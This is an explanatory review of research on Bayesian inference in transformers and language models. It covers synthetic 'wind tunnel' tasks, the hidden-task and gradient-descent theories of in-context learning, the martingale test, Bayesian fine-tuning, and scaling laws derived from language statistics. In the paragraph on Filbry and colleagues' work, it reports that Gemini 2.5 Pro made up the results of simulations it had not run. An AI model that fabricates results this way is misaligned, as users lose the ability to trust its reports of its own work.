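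To see whether the second transformer had learned a general rule, Agarwal and colleagues trained it on 20 steps and tested it on 30 and 50. Its entropy error rose from 0.000075 bits at 20 steps to 0.0125 at 30 and 0.029 at 50, with no jump at step 20. They also trained a version without attention in the top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps, but 0.56 at 30 and 1.79 at 50. Two networks can therefore be almost perfect at the training length even though they have learned quite different things. A model can also extrapolate well without following Bayes' rule exactly. *Universal priors* (2026) took a related approach to a statistical estimation problem. It reports that a transformer came very close to the ideal estimator on its training distribution, but that its behaviour on longer inputs fitted a modified posterior that weights the evidence differently.

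The wind tunnel study also compared four architectures. Mamba is a newer design that compresses the past into a fixed-size state and lets each token influence what the state keeps. The MLP is a plain feed-forward network that takes the whole context at once. In a third task, associative recall, the model sees a list of symbol pairs and must later give the partner of one of the symbols.

| Architecture | Mapping, entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov, entropy error (bits) | Associative recall |
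|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of three abilities: accumulating evidence, updating beliefs about something that changes, and looking up an earlier item by its content. They credit the transformer with all three, Mamba with the first two, and the LSTM with only the first.

 

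There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. The transformer in the table has 2.7 million parameters and an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task. A transformer of almost the same size that was tuned for that task had an error about 650 times smaller, so Mamba's lead may reflect the training settings. The LSTM's score of 0.5% is also suspicious. Picking at random from the partners in the 16 listed pairs would score about 6%, so the LSTM had not learned that the answer was in the list. That looks more like failed training than a specific inability to look things up. Agarwal and colleagues say that their results describe standard training and not the limits of each design.

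### Choosing between kinds of rule

In the mapping task, the kind of rule is always the same. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, made the kind of rule uncertain as well. Half the time, their generator picks a rotation, which adds a fixed number to every input and wraps around at 16. Otherwise it picks a one-to-one mapping of the 16 symbols at random. The first input-output pair leaves the odds even, because it has probability 1/16 under both kinds of rule. A second pair that fits the same rotation has probability 1 under a rotation and 1/15 under an arbitrary mapping, so the odds of a rotation rise to 15 to 1, a probability of 0.94. A third matching pair multiplies the odds by 14 and raises the probability to 0.995.

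A transformer with 2.8 million parameters had an entropy error of 0.12 bits on this task, and one with 25 million had 0.008. Dalal and colleagues then renamed the symbols at random in every sequence and added a header that gave their order. Each sequence still contained all the information needed for the ideal prediction, but the error rose to 1.28 bits, and was still 1.17 with a model of 316 million parameters. When the renaming stayed the same across all sequences, the error was 0.009. The difficulty was in combining a new set of names with arithmetic. A network trained only to translate the names scored 100%, while one that had to translate and add scored 18.6%.

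The networks had no such trouble with mappings made of swaps, where if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3. Recognising a swap takes only matching, not arithmetic, and the error was about 0.01 bits with or without renaming. But both the 2.8-million and the 25-million-parameter models failed to learn rules of the form *ax* + *b*, with errors of about 1.1 bits. Dalal and colleagues did not try the longer training or the gradual curriculum that had helped with rotations, so these rules may still be learnable. The theorem guarantees that the posterior predictive distribution has the lowest loss in all these tasks, but in several of them the trained networks' predictions were far from it.

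### From small networks to large language models

Agarwal and colleagues regard their tasks as a lower bound. They argue that a model that can't follow Bayes' rule when the posterior is known can't do it in natural language either, and that the success of small transformers suggests similar mechanisms may underlie reasoning in large ones.

The near-exact match establishes that a transformer with 2.7 million parameters can represent these functions and that ordinary training can find them. It is weaker evidence about reasoning. The mapping task, for instance, can be solved simply by giving equal probability to every symbol that has not yet appeared as an output. A network can do that with a checklist of 20 symbols and no representation of the possible mappings, and the LSTM did it about as well as the transformer. The match may also be due more to the training than to transformers in general,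 because the training rewarded exactly the ideal function and supplied unlimited fresh data from one fixed prior. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) takes the view that Bayesian prediction depends on the training environment and is not inherent in the model.

We can test whether a large model's predictions are Bayesian without knowing its prior. If the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's forecast for the next observation must equal its forecast for a later observation, averaged over the continuations it generates itself. Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violated this condition on several toy tasks. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports their conclusion that these models are not Bayesian in general, and proposes a way to stabilise the models' beliefs.

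The wind tunnel team looked for the mechanism and found that internal activity in the last layer of the small transformers lay along a curve ordered by uncertainty. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, found a similar arrangement in Pythia, Llama 3 and other models trained on real text. However, any model that outputs probabilities has to encode how certain it is, whether or not it uses Bayes' rule. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the uncertainty direction from one layer of a Pythia model, its Bayesian-like behaviour did not deteriorate in proportion. They also measured another predicted sign, attention that narrows from layer to layer, and found that it narrowed by about 86% in some models but by about 5% in a DeepSeek model. They do not claim that these models compute true posteriors for natural language.

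Dalal and colleagues tested five commercial models, now superseded, on the swap task. The models became more certain as evidence accumulated, as predicted, but GPT-4o's entropy error of 0.60 bits was 55 times that of the small transformer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower entropy error, 0.55 bits, but the largest error of the five in judging which kind of rule applied. The comparison is also unfair, because the prompt did not include the fact that half the mappings consisted of swaps. A model with a different prior should give different answers, even if it follows Bayes' rule perfectly. Dalal and colleagues also had to estimate the models' probabilities from the top five tokens or from 20 samples.

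Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, avoided the problem of the unknown prior by stating the prior in the prompt. Their generator invents eight classes of protein and a set of experiments, and the model receives all the relevant probabilities. Without written reasoning, every model they tested was far from the exact posterior. With reasoning, three recent open models came close to it, and the remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of simulations it had not run. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the reference.

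These results count against the lower-bound argument, since the same models failed without reasoning and succeeded with it. They also show that a large model can reach the right posterior by writing out the calculation, whereas the small transformers made their predictions directly. The fact that both match the right posterior is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

### Predicting the diversity of answers

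A prediction can reach real models more easily if it doesn't depend on a particular mechanism or prior. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, derived one about the complaint that language models give answers that are too alike. They measure this by the collision probability *C*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For *K* equally likely answers it is 1/*K*. They proved that a model *q* and its target *p* satisfy

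$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

A collision involves two draws, so its probability under *p* and *q* can differ by at most the total variation distance between pairs of draws. The KL divergence for two independent draws is twice that for one, so Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of the single-draw KL divergence. Since that divergence is the model's extra loss above the minimum, a model that approaches the minimum loss must also approach the right diversity.

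The theorem doesn't determine whether a partly trained model repeats itself too much or too little. To study this, Skobelev and colleagues built a language of 1,024 tokens in which the previous 16 tokens determine the exact probability of each next one. They trained 10,000 small models, 100 at each of 100 dataset sizes, which let them separate random variation between runs from errors that the runs shared. Random variation always increases collisions on average, but shared errors can increase or decrease them. The models were too diverse with the least data and too repetitive with most larger amounts. In a second language, Skobelev and colleagues first trained the models to favour 32 common tokens. This bias increased collisions only at intermediate dataset sizes, so the initial bias did not determine whether the models were too repetitive or too diverse later in training.

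They then fine-tuned four real models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had 1.6 to 2.9 times as many collisions as the human respondents. After about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started with a ratio near 1, but on one survey the ratio rose to 2.22 after fine-tuning on a small amount of data before coming back down. On programming problems, two models started too diverse and two too repetitive. All four ended closer to the human level, though one only slightly.

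This is good evidence that language models don't have to give repetitive answers. But a model's answers can have the right diversity and still be wrong, just as a prediction can have the right entropy and still be wrong. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B had a nearly perfect collision ratio of 0.99 on the General Social Survey, yet it typically put at least 30% of its probability on the wrong answers. Fine-tuning also reduced this typical figure, to between 6% and 11% across the models and surveys.

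The bound gives little guidance for long outputs, because it is uninformative once the KL divergence over a whole answer exceeds one nat, and small errors add up over the hundreds of tokens in a program. It also applies only to the distribution that is the training target. Many chat models are trained further on human preferences, which rewards some answers over others, so even a perfectly trained model may give more or less diverse answers than people do.

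## Changing the mix of tasks to learn how models use examples in a prompt

The best possible prediction depends on the prior, so researchers can test theories of in-context learning by changing the prior and observing how the model's answers change. For example, a good theory should predict how the answers differ when the training data contain sixty tasks instead of sixty thousand. The two main theories are that a model uses the examples in a prompt to infer which hidden task they come from, and that it internally runs a learning algorithm, gradient descent, as it reads the prompt. Both worked well on synthetic data but less well on models trained on real text.

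### Recognising a task, or training on it

The hidden-task theory has to explain why prompts work even though they don't look like documents. A biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt that lists people with their nationalities jumps from each nationality to a new name, which is misleading evidence about the kind of text it is. The main theorem of Xie and colleagues compares this misleading evidence with the useful evidence. The useful evidence against each wrong concept is the KL divergence between the right concept's predictions and the wrong one's, summed over the tokens of one example. If this sum exceeds a fixed allowance for the jumps between examples, the wrong concept's posterior probability shrinks exponentially as examples are added. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding jumps.

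The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept was among the training concepts. In-context learning failed when Xie and colleagues gave a small transformer prompts from five concepts it had not seen in training.

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a network, adjusting the weights step by step to lower the error. Suppose the task is to predict *y* = *wx* from a few examples, starting from the guess *w* = 0. One step on the squared error gives

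$$w_1 = \eta \sum_i x_i y_i$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The prediction for a new input *x* is therefore η Σ (*x<sub>i</sub>x*)*y<sub>i</sub>*. Each earlier output counts in proportion to the match between its input and the new one, and an attention layer computes just this sort of sum. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, wrote down weights with which one layer of linear attention makes exactly this prediction. (Linear attention leaves out the softmax, a normalising step in ordinary transformers.) They also found that the weights of trained networks matched the construction, after allowing for equivalent ways of writing it. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) then proved that, for linear regression data, these weights give a single linear layer the lowest loss it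 can reach.

The two theories can both be true, because one describes the answer and the other a procedure for reaching it. With enough steps, gradient descent reaches the ordinary least-squares answer. Akyürek and colleagues also showed in 2022 that transformers can carry out gradient descent. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) reports that Akyürek's group saw this behaviour only in small models, while larger ones behaved like exact least squares. Von Oswald's group held that larger models still use gradient descent, but transform the data first.

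Even for linear networks, "gradient descent" can become a loose description. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) studied a two-layer linear transformer, with weights shared across layers, on two-dimensional regression problems. When the prompt contains 15 or more examples, the best weights also rotate the direction of the gradient step.

### Regression with a known answer

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set up the regression task that most of this research uses. Each input is a list of 20 random numbers, and the output is their weighted sum. The generator draws new weights for every sequence. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on 32 million such sequences.

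The examples had no noise, so 20 of them determined the weights exactly, and least squares had zero error with 20 or more. The transformer's squared error, divided by the number of dimensions, was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. It could not have done this by memorizing weights from training, because the closest match among 32 million memorized sets of weights would give an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained on only 10,000 different sets, the closest match would have given an error of about 0.5, but the model did about as well as before.

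They also compared the transformer with simpler methods, one of which averages the products *x<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub>* and uses the result as the weights. This is the same as one step of gradient descent from zero, with a learning rate of one over the number of examples, and it did far worse than the transformer. The 12-layer transformer therefore does something better than that single step, although it could be taking several steps.

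In Garg's main experiment the weights could take any value, so there was one natural prior. If the generator instead uses a fixed list of training tasks, there are two natural priors. The first is the list itself, and a predictor that uses it estimates which of the listed tasks produced the examples. The second is the continuous distribution that the listed tasks were drawn from.

The two can disagree sharply. Take one dimension, noise with variance 0.25 and a single example, *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.5. If slopes come from a standard normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression, which is least squares pulled towards zero:

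$$\hat w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{0.5}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

Suppose that training only ever used slopes of +1 and −1, equally often. Each slope gets a weight of exp(−(*y* − *wx*)²/2σ²), which is exp(−0.5) = 0.607 for +1 and exp(−4.5) = 0.011 for −1. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, +1 has probability 0.982, and the average slope is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.96. If the true slope is 0.5, the two predictors still disagree as examples are added, because ridge regression approaches 0.5 while the predictor limited to +1 and −1 assigns more and more probability to +1.

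A single gradient step gives a different estimate. For one-example prompts with normally distributed slopes and inputs, the average squared error after a step of size η, excluding noise in the answer, is 1 − 2η + 3.25η². This error is lowest at η = 0.31, which gives an estimated slope of 0.15. One observation is therefore enough to distinguish the three candidate predictors, which is the main attraction of this task.

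### From a list of tasks to the general rule

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks on the pretraining list. They drew the tasks on each list from a normal distribution, and used eight dimensions, up to 16 examples per prompt and the same noise variance of 0.25. After training, they measured how far the transformer's predictions were from those of each ideal predictor, on listed tasks and on new ones.

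With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the transformer behaved like the predictor that is given the list. It was nearly perfect on those tasks but poor on new ones, much like the small transformer that failed on Xie's unseen concepts. With longer lists, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and it did better on new tasks than the list predictor could.

Training longer on the same list of tasks gave a more surprising result. If a model is learning the prior in its training data, more sequences per task should always bring it closer to the list predictor. This was true up to 2<sup>14</sup> tasks (16,384). From 2<sup>15</sup> tasks (32,768) upwards, more training brought the model closer to ridge regression instead. The list predictor still had the lowest possible training loss, as the general proof about the posterior requires, so the transformer was getting better at new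 tasks without reaching that minimum.

To test whether the network was just unable to store so many tasks precisely, Raventós and colleagues blurred the list by replacing each task with a small cloud of similar ones. They chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better than the blurred list. But capacity did affect where the switch came. In a smaller model it came between 2<sup>11</sup> and 2<sup>12</sup> tasks, and adding layers to that model moved it to longer lists. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, moved it to shorter ones.

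This result clearly contradicts one version of the hidden-task theory and partly supports another. A transformer trained on thousands of tasks does not do Bayesian inference with those tasks as the prior, but its predictions still match those of a Bayesian predictor with a broader prior than the training data justified.

### Fit against complexity

That leaves the question of why a network would choose the broader prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed that training trades fit against complexity. The list predictor fits the training data better, but it has to store every task. The general predictor is much simpler. They treat the trained model as a weighted average of the two, in which the log odds of the list predictor are

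$$\log \frac{P(\text{list})}{P(\text{general})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

Here *N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is the list predictor's advantage in loss, and Δ*K*<sup>β</sup> is shorthand for its extra complexity after raising each predictor's complexity to the power β. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data needed for each predictor with standard programs. The only free parameters, α, β and γ, set how quickly evidence accumulates, how heavily complexity counts, and the overall scale of the evidence.

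Early in training, *N* is small, so the complexity term dominates and the model generalises. As *N* grows, the loss term outweighs the complexity term and the model starts to behave as though it had memorised the list. The formula also predicts when this change happens. If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term makes the change come four times later. With a very long list, the two predictors make nearly the same predictions, so Δ*L* approaches zero and the change may never come.

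Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on regression, classification and a task in which the model is given a series of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. They fitted the three numbers to the predictions of models from part of the range of training lengths and list sizes, then used the formula to predict the outputs of the remaining models. Across 72 such grids of training length and list size, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression models' predictions. The average agreement for classification was 0.92, and the average rank correlation for the urn task was 0.97.

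This is much stronger evidence than a match in direction, because the formula predicts how the answers change across hundreds of combinations of conditions. But its three fitted numbers depend on the task, and β falls as the network's MLP layers get wider, so the formula can't predict what a new kind of network will do. It also assumes that only two predictors matter, and Wurgaft and colleagues mostly tested it on sequences from the training tasks. In one test of when networks shift from generalising to memorising, the last two points departed from the predicted curve.

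They also dispute part of the earlier result. Raventós and colleagues had concluded that models with many training tasks only move towards the general predictor, but in the urn task such models kept drifting slowly towards the list predictor. The earlier regression experiments included small models trained for 2 million steps, and these showed no such drift. The two groups disagree about where a model would end up with endless training, but both find that a model trained on enough different tasks handles new ones well for a very long time during training.

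There is no formula yet for applying these results to a language model. As Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a web corpus into tasks, let alone count them. The threshold of 2<sup>14</sup> to 2<sup>15</sup> tasks therefore can't be applied to language models, though the prediction that more varied training data improve learning from prompts can be.

### Does LLaMA use gradient descent?

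Shen and colleagues begin by objecting to the earlier synthetic experiments. Garg, Akyürek and von Oswald all trained their models on sequences of inputs and outputs from one family of tasks, then tested them on more of the same. Those models learned from examples because training rewarded them for it. A language model is trained to predict ordinary text, and its ability to use examples emerges without being a training goal. Evidence that a transformer can run gradient descent when trained to do regression is therefore weak evidence that LLaMA does. Xie's experiment avoids this objection because its training documents were not prompts, but it tested the other theory.

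The hand-written weights also look unlike those of real models. Shen and colleagues calculated that scaling von Oswald's construction to LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model, would require over 99.99% of the entries in some attention matrices to be zero. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices were far less sparse.

Their main argument is about the order of examples. Ordinary gradient descent on a batch averages the error over all the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. If in-context learning were the same algorithm, the order of examples in a prompt wouldn't matter either. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. Order would affect gradient descent too if the network processed examples one at a time, as Akyürek's construction does. But when Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model with two order-sensitive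 forms of gradient descent, the results still varied much less than those from the prompts.

They then compared the two kinds of learning directly on four classification datasets. They either put up to eight examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples, and looked at the ten most likely next tokens. These predictions agreed more between two prompts with the same examples in a different order than between either prompt and the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. Prompting usually did better with the same few examples, and on the news task fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

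This is good evidence against the strong claim that in-context learning in LLaMA is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the network contains a small hidden model and updates only that. Nobody knows where such a model would be, so Shen and colleagues guessed, fine-tuning one set of attention weights in either a middle layer or a deep one. Neither matched the effect of the prompts, but there are far too many other subsets of weights to try them all.

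### The martingale test

The hidden-task theory is harder to refute, because a surprising answer could always come from an unknown prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, got round this with the test mentioned earlier, which compares a model's forecast for the next observation with its forecast for a later one. The test works for any prior, provided that the order of the observations carries no information. The two forecasts must then be equal, which is called the martingale property:

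$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$$

where *Z<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th observation and the right-hand side averages over everything that the model itself might generate in between.

For example, suppose someone considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely and then sees three heads in five tosses. Their forecast for heads on the next toss is (3 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 0.571. If that toss comes up heads, the forecast for the one after it rises to 0.625, and if it comes up tails, it falls to 0.5. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.571 × 0.625 + 0.429 × 0.5 = 0.571, the same as the original forecast. A model that also starts at 0.571 but moves to 0.70 after heads and 0.50 after tails has an average forecast of 0.61, so its forecast has drifted even though no real coin was tossed.

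Falck and colleagues use the example of a clinical trial to explain why this matters. Suppose a company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the forecasts drift, the conclusion depends on how many patients the model has simulated and in what order.

In these tests, Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, all now old, each continued a list of observations many times. With 50 coin tosses in the prompt and 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. There were more failures with 100 generated tosses. When the observations were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main version of the test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the reference predictor in other versions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a task about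 symptoms and diseases described in words.

Some of the long-run failures could come from small errors that build up. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it has a 22% chance of having done so after 25 steps and a 63% chance after 100. Falck and colleagues expected this, so they kept most continuations short and removed outliers. Small errors less easily explain the failures on short lists of numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been trained further to follow instructions, which Falck and colleagues suggest may be why they did worse than the older GPT-3 on coins.

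A separate test measured how quickly uncertainty falls as the prompt includes more tosses. A Bayesian predictor's continuations should imply increasingly similar values for the coin's bias. The spread of these values shrank at fairly close to the expected rate for GPT-3 and Mistral, but too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. For GPT-3.5, the spread was also too small when the prompt contained only a few tosses.

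### Bayesian under some other assumptions

Wurgaft and colleagues respond to the sceptics by replacing the question of whether in-context learning is Bayesian with "under what assumptions is it Bayesian". A model that does not use its list of training tasks looks irrational if the only goal is to minimise training loss, but the same behaviour can be optimal if there is also a preference for simple solutions.

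The danger in this reply is that almost any behaviour can count as Bayesian if the assumptions can be chosen freely enough. Their version limits this freedom by taking the complexities from compression programs and using three fitted numbers to account for a whole grid of models. Even so, their successful formula is not fully Bayesian, because its weights on the two predictors come from training and stay the same throughout a prompt, whereas exact inference would update them with every example. Such a predictor can itself fail the martingale test, though only slightly.

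Choosing a different prior over tasks doesn't answer Falck and colleagues either, because their test applies to every such prior. A defender of the Bayesian account has to give up the assumption that order carries no information, which is reasonable for a model trained on real text, where order nearly always matters. In the earlier example of a source that can switch between careful and careless, the probability that the source is careful is 0.60 after a false statement followed by a true one, but 0.45 after the same statements in the opposite order. A perfect Bayesian predictor trained on such documents would be sensitive to order and fail the martingale test.

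So order sensitivity is evidence against batch gradient descent, but not against Bayesian inference in general. The behaviour of Xie's own small transformers supports this. They were trained on data from a generator built for the hidden-task theory, and their accuracy still depended heavily on the order of the examples. However, this defence makes the theory less useful. To predict anything about a real prompt, its supporters would have to state which order-dependent prior the model has learned and derive the size of the order effects, which Xie's theorem doesn't do.

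For large pretrained models, the evidence supports only modest claims. Examples help a model settle on a task, and Shen and colleagues suggest that LLaMA may recognise the task and use what it learned in pretraining, instead of learning the task afresh. That is close to Xie's original idea. The stronger claim, that the model treats examples as unordered evidence and updates on them exactly, fails at least for the models that Falck and colleagues tested. Filbry and colleagues found that more recent models can come close to an exact posterior, but those models did so by writing out the calculation.

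### Teaching a model to be Bayesian

Fine-tuning might produce a Bayesian predictor even if pretraining doesn't. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a synthetic task about flights. An invented user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. Because the preferences come from a short list of possible values, a program can compute the exact posterior and the best recommendation after every round.

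Qiu and colleagues had already made two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They trained one to copy the ideal Bayesian program's recommendations, including those that turned out to be wrong, and the other to give the user's true choice. On new users, the Bayes-trained model agreed with the ideal program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. The original Gemma stayed near chance (one in three), despite having the same evidence in its prompt.

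Measuring agreement with the ideal program favours the model trained to copy it, so Tsvilodub and colleagues did not rely on that score alone. When the Bayes-trained model was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last. For the other model, these figures were 48% and 26%. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model's accuracy, whereas shuffling the prompts did make a difference in LLaMA.

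They then tested whether the models use beliefs about the user. A simple linear readout could recover approximate beliefs from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, and the beliefs recovered from the Bayes-trained model were closer to the exact posterior. Because information can be present in a network without affecting its output, they also overwrote part of the internal activity with a pattern for, say, a user who strongly prefers low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 on this test, where 0.5 is chance, and the other model scored 0.52. Random patterns of the same size had almost no effect.

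Moving patterns between the models showed that the beliefs accounted for only part of the difference. With patterns from the Bayes-trained model, the other model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61, still well below 0.77. In another experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues had an ordinary program choose the flight using the beliefs they had read out. This improved agreement with the ideal program by only 2 percentage points for the Bayes-trained model but by 9 points for the other, which evidently contained useful information that it was not using.

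These tests examine more than whether outputs match, and the overall pattern also held in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. But they cover only one task, on which the models had received special training, so they can't support the claim that ordinary pretraining produces Bayesian inference. The Bayes-trained model also doesn't seem to follow the textbook procedure of updating a belief after each round. When Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted its attention so that it could only pass a running belief from one round to the next, agreement with the ideal program fell from 84% to 56%. When they let it gather the evidence from all rounds at once but blocked the running belief, agreement fell only to 68%.

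## Predicting how error falls as training data grows

The theories of in-context learning gave exact numbers for small transformers, but none for a model trained on real text. Theories of how loss falls with more training data have been extended to such models. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) worked out a mechanism on an invented grammar in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) then used this mechanism in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* to predict how fast loss falls with more data for models trained on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles.

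### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's loss falls as its training data, its number of weights or its computing budget grows. The basic form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, is

$$L(D) = L_\infty + A\,D^{-\alpha}$$

Here *D* is the amount of training data, *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the floor that the loss approaches as *D* grows, and *A* and α are constants. The exponent α is usually small for language models, so the loss falls slowly as data is added. If α is 0.185, doubling the data removes only 12% of the loss above the floor, and halving the loss above the floor takes 42 times as much data.

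The data scaling law applies only while data are the limiting factor, because a model with too few weights can't benefit from more text. Developers use scaling laws to divide a training budget between larger models and more text, but they get the exponents by fitting curves to finished training runs. A theory should be able to derive the exponent from the training text.

### A grammar with random rules

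Cagnetta and Wyart used the random hierarchy model, a family of probabilistic context-free grammars whose symbols are arranged in levels. Each rule replaces a hidden symbol with *s* symbols from the level below, so every sentence has a tree of the same shape, with one symbol at the top and the tokens at the bottom. Every level has *v* different symbols. Each hidden symbol has *m* equally likely expansions, drawn at random when the researcher creates the grammar, and no two symbols share an expansion.

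With three levels of rules, *v* = 32, *m* = 8 and *s* = 2, a sentence has eight tokens, and the model's task is to predict the last from the other seven. Two tokens with the same parent can form only 32 × 8 = 256 of the 1,024 conceivable pairs, so the seventh token carries a lot of information about the eighth, while earlier tokens carry less.

To see how much less, consider the last token and an earlier one whose nearest shared ancestor is ℓ levels up. To produce both, the generator picks the ancestor (*v* options), an expansion of it (*m* options), and then one expansion on each of the two branches at every lower level (*m*² options per level). The number of equally likely combinations is

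$$K = v \cdot m \cdot m^{2(\ell-1)} = v\,m^{2\ell-1}$$

Each of the *K* combinations ends in one of the *v*² possible token pairs. Since the rules are random, the combinations fall on the pairs roughly at random. Each pair receives *K*/*v*² combinations on average, and the typical deviation from this average is its square root, √*K*/*v*. The correlation is the typical difference between a pair's actual probability and its probability if the two tokens were independent. Dividing the deviation by *K* to convert counts into probabilities gives a correlation of about 1/(*v*√*K*). Each further level multiplies *K* by *m*² and so divides the correlation by *m*. In this grammar, tokens that share only a grandparent are one eighth as correlated as tokens that share a parent.

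A finite training set hides the weaker correlations. *D* sentences are like *D* balls thrown into the same boxes, so even two unrelated tokens will appear to have a correlation of about 1/(*v*√*D*). A real correlation stands out from this sampling noise only when *D* is larger than *K*:

| Levels up to shared ancestor | Earlier tokens within reach | Sentences needed, *v*·*m*<sup>2ℓ−1</sup> | Last tokens still possible (average) | Upper bound on loss (nats) |
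|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | – | 32 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 256 | 8.7 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 1,048,576 | 1.7 | 0.54 |

In their fuller calculation, Cagnetta and Wyart multiply each of these data sizes by 1/(1 − *m*/*v*<sup>*s*−1</sup>), which is 4/3 here. The theory predicts that loss will fall in steps, each needing 64 times as much data as the one before.

The model also has to use the correlations it detects to improve its predictions. The last token depends on an earlier pair only through the pair's parent, so all eight expansions of one parent have the same correlations with the last token. A learner can therefore group these expansions, treat the group as a single hidden symbol, and repeat this one level up. A learner that groups expansions would need to see about a million sentences, while one that memorised contexts would need nearly all of the grammar's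 67 million possible sentences.

When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on such data, the loss fell in steps near the predicted training set sizes. Models with a shortened context followed the same curve for the first steps and then levelled off. The researchers also checked whether a convolutional network's internal activity changed when they replaced one expansion of a hidden symbol with another expansion of the same symbol. The network's deeper layers stopped responding to the replacement at about the predicted sizes, which suggests they had come to represent the hidden symbol. But the theory does not capture some differences between architectures, and there is no proof that gradient descent follows the grouping procedure.

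### First checks on real text

Natural sentences don't have trees of one fixed shape, so their correlations fall smoothly and not in steps. The argument needs only a rate of decay, though. In the grammar above, doubling the distance between tokens divides the correlation by about 8, which is roughly a power law, *n*<sup>−β</sup>, with β = 3. If correlations in real text also follow a power law, the usable context *n*\* is the distance at which they sink to the level of the sampling noise:

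$$(n^*)^{-\beta} \propto D^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that this holds for real language and tested it on lines from Shakespeare and articles from Wikipedia, treating each character as a token. In Shakespeare, β was about 1.4, so using twice as long a context should take about seven times as much data. They trained small transformers with different context lengths. For each length, the loss fell with more data and then levelled off, and the amount of data at which it levelled off grew with context length at about the predicted rate. The Wikipedia results also agreed with the prediction.

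This confirmed a prediction about where the curves flatten. The exponent α, which determines how steeply the curves fall before they flatten, still came from fitting the measured losses.

### An exponent from two properties of text

To predict α as well, Cagnetta and colleagues needed to know how much a longer context helps. They used the conditional entropy *H<sub>n</sub>*, which is the uncertainty about the next token that remains for an ideal predictor that sees the previous *n* tokens. They assumed that it falls towards its limit as a power law with exponent γ. If a model trained on *D* tokens predicts almost ideally within its usable context and gains nothing from earlier tokens, its loss is about *H<sub>n</sub>* at *n* = *n*\*. Substituting the formula for *n*\* gives

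$$L(D) - H_\infty \;\propto\; (n^*)^{-\gamma} \;\propto\; D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

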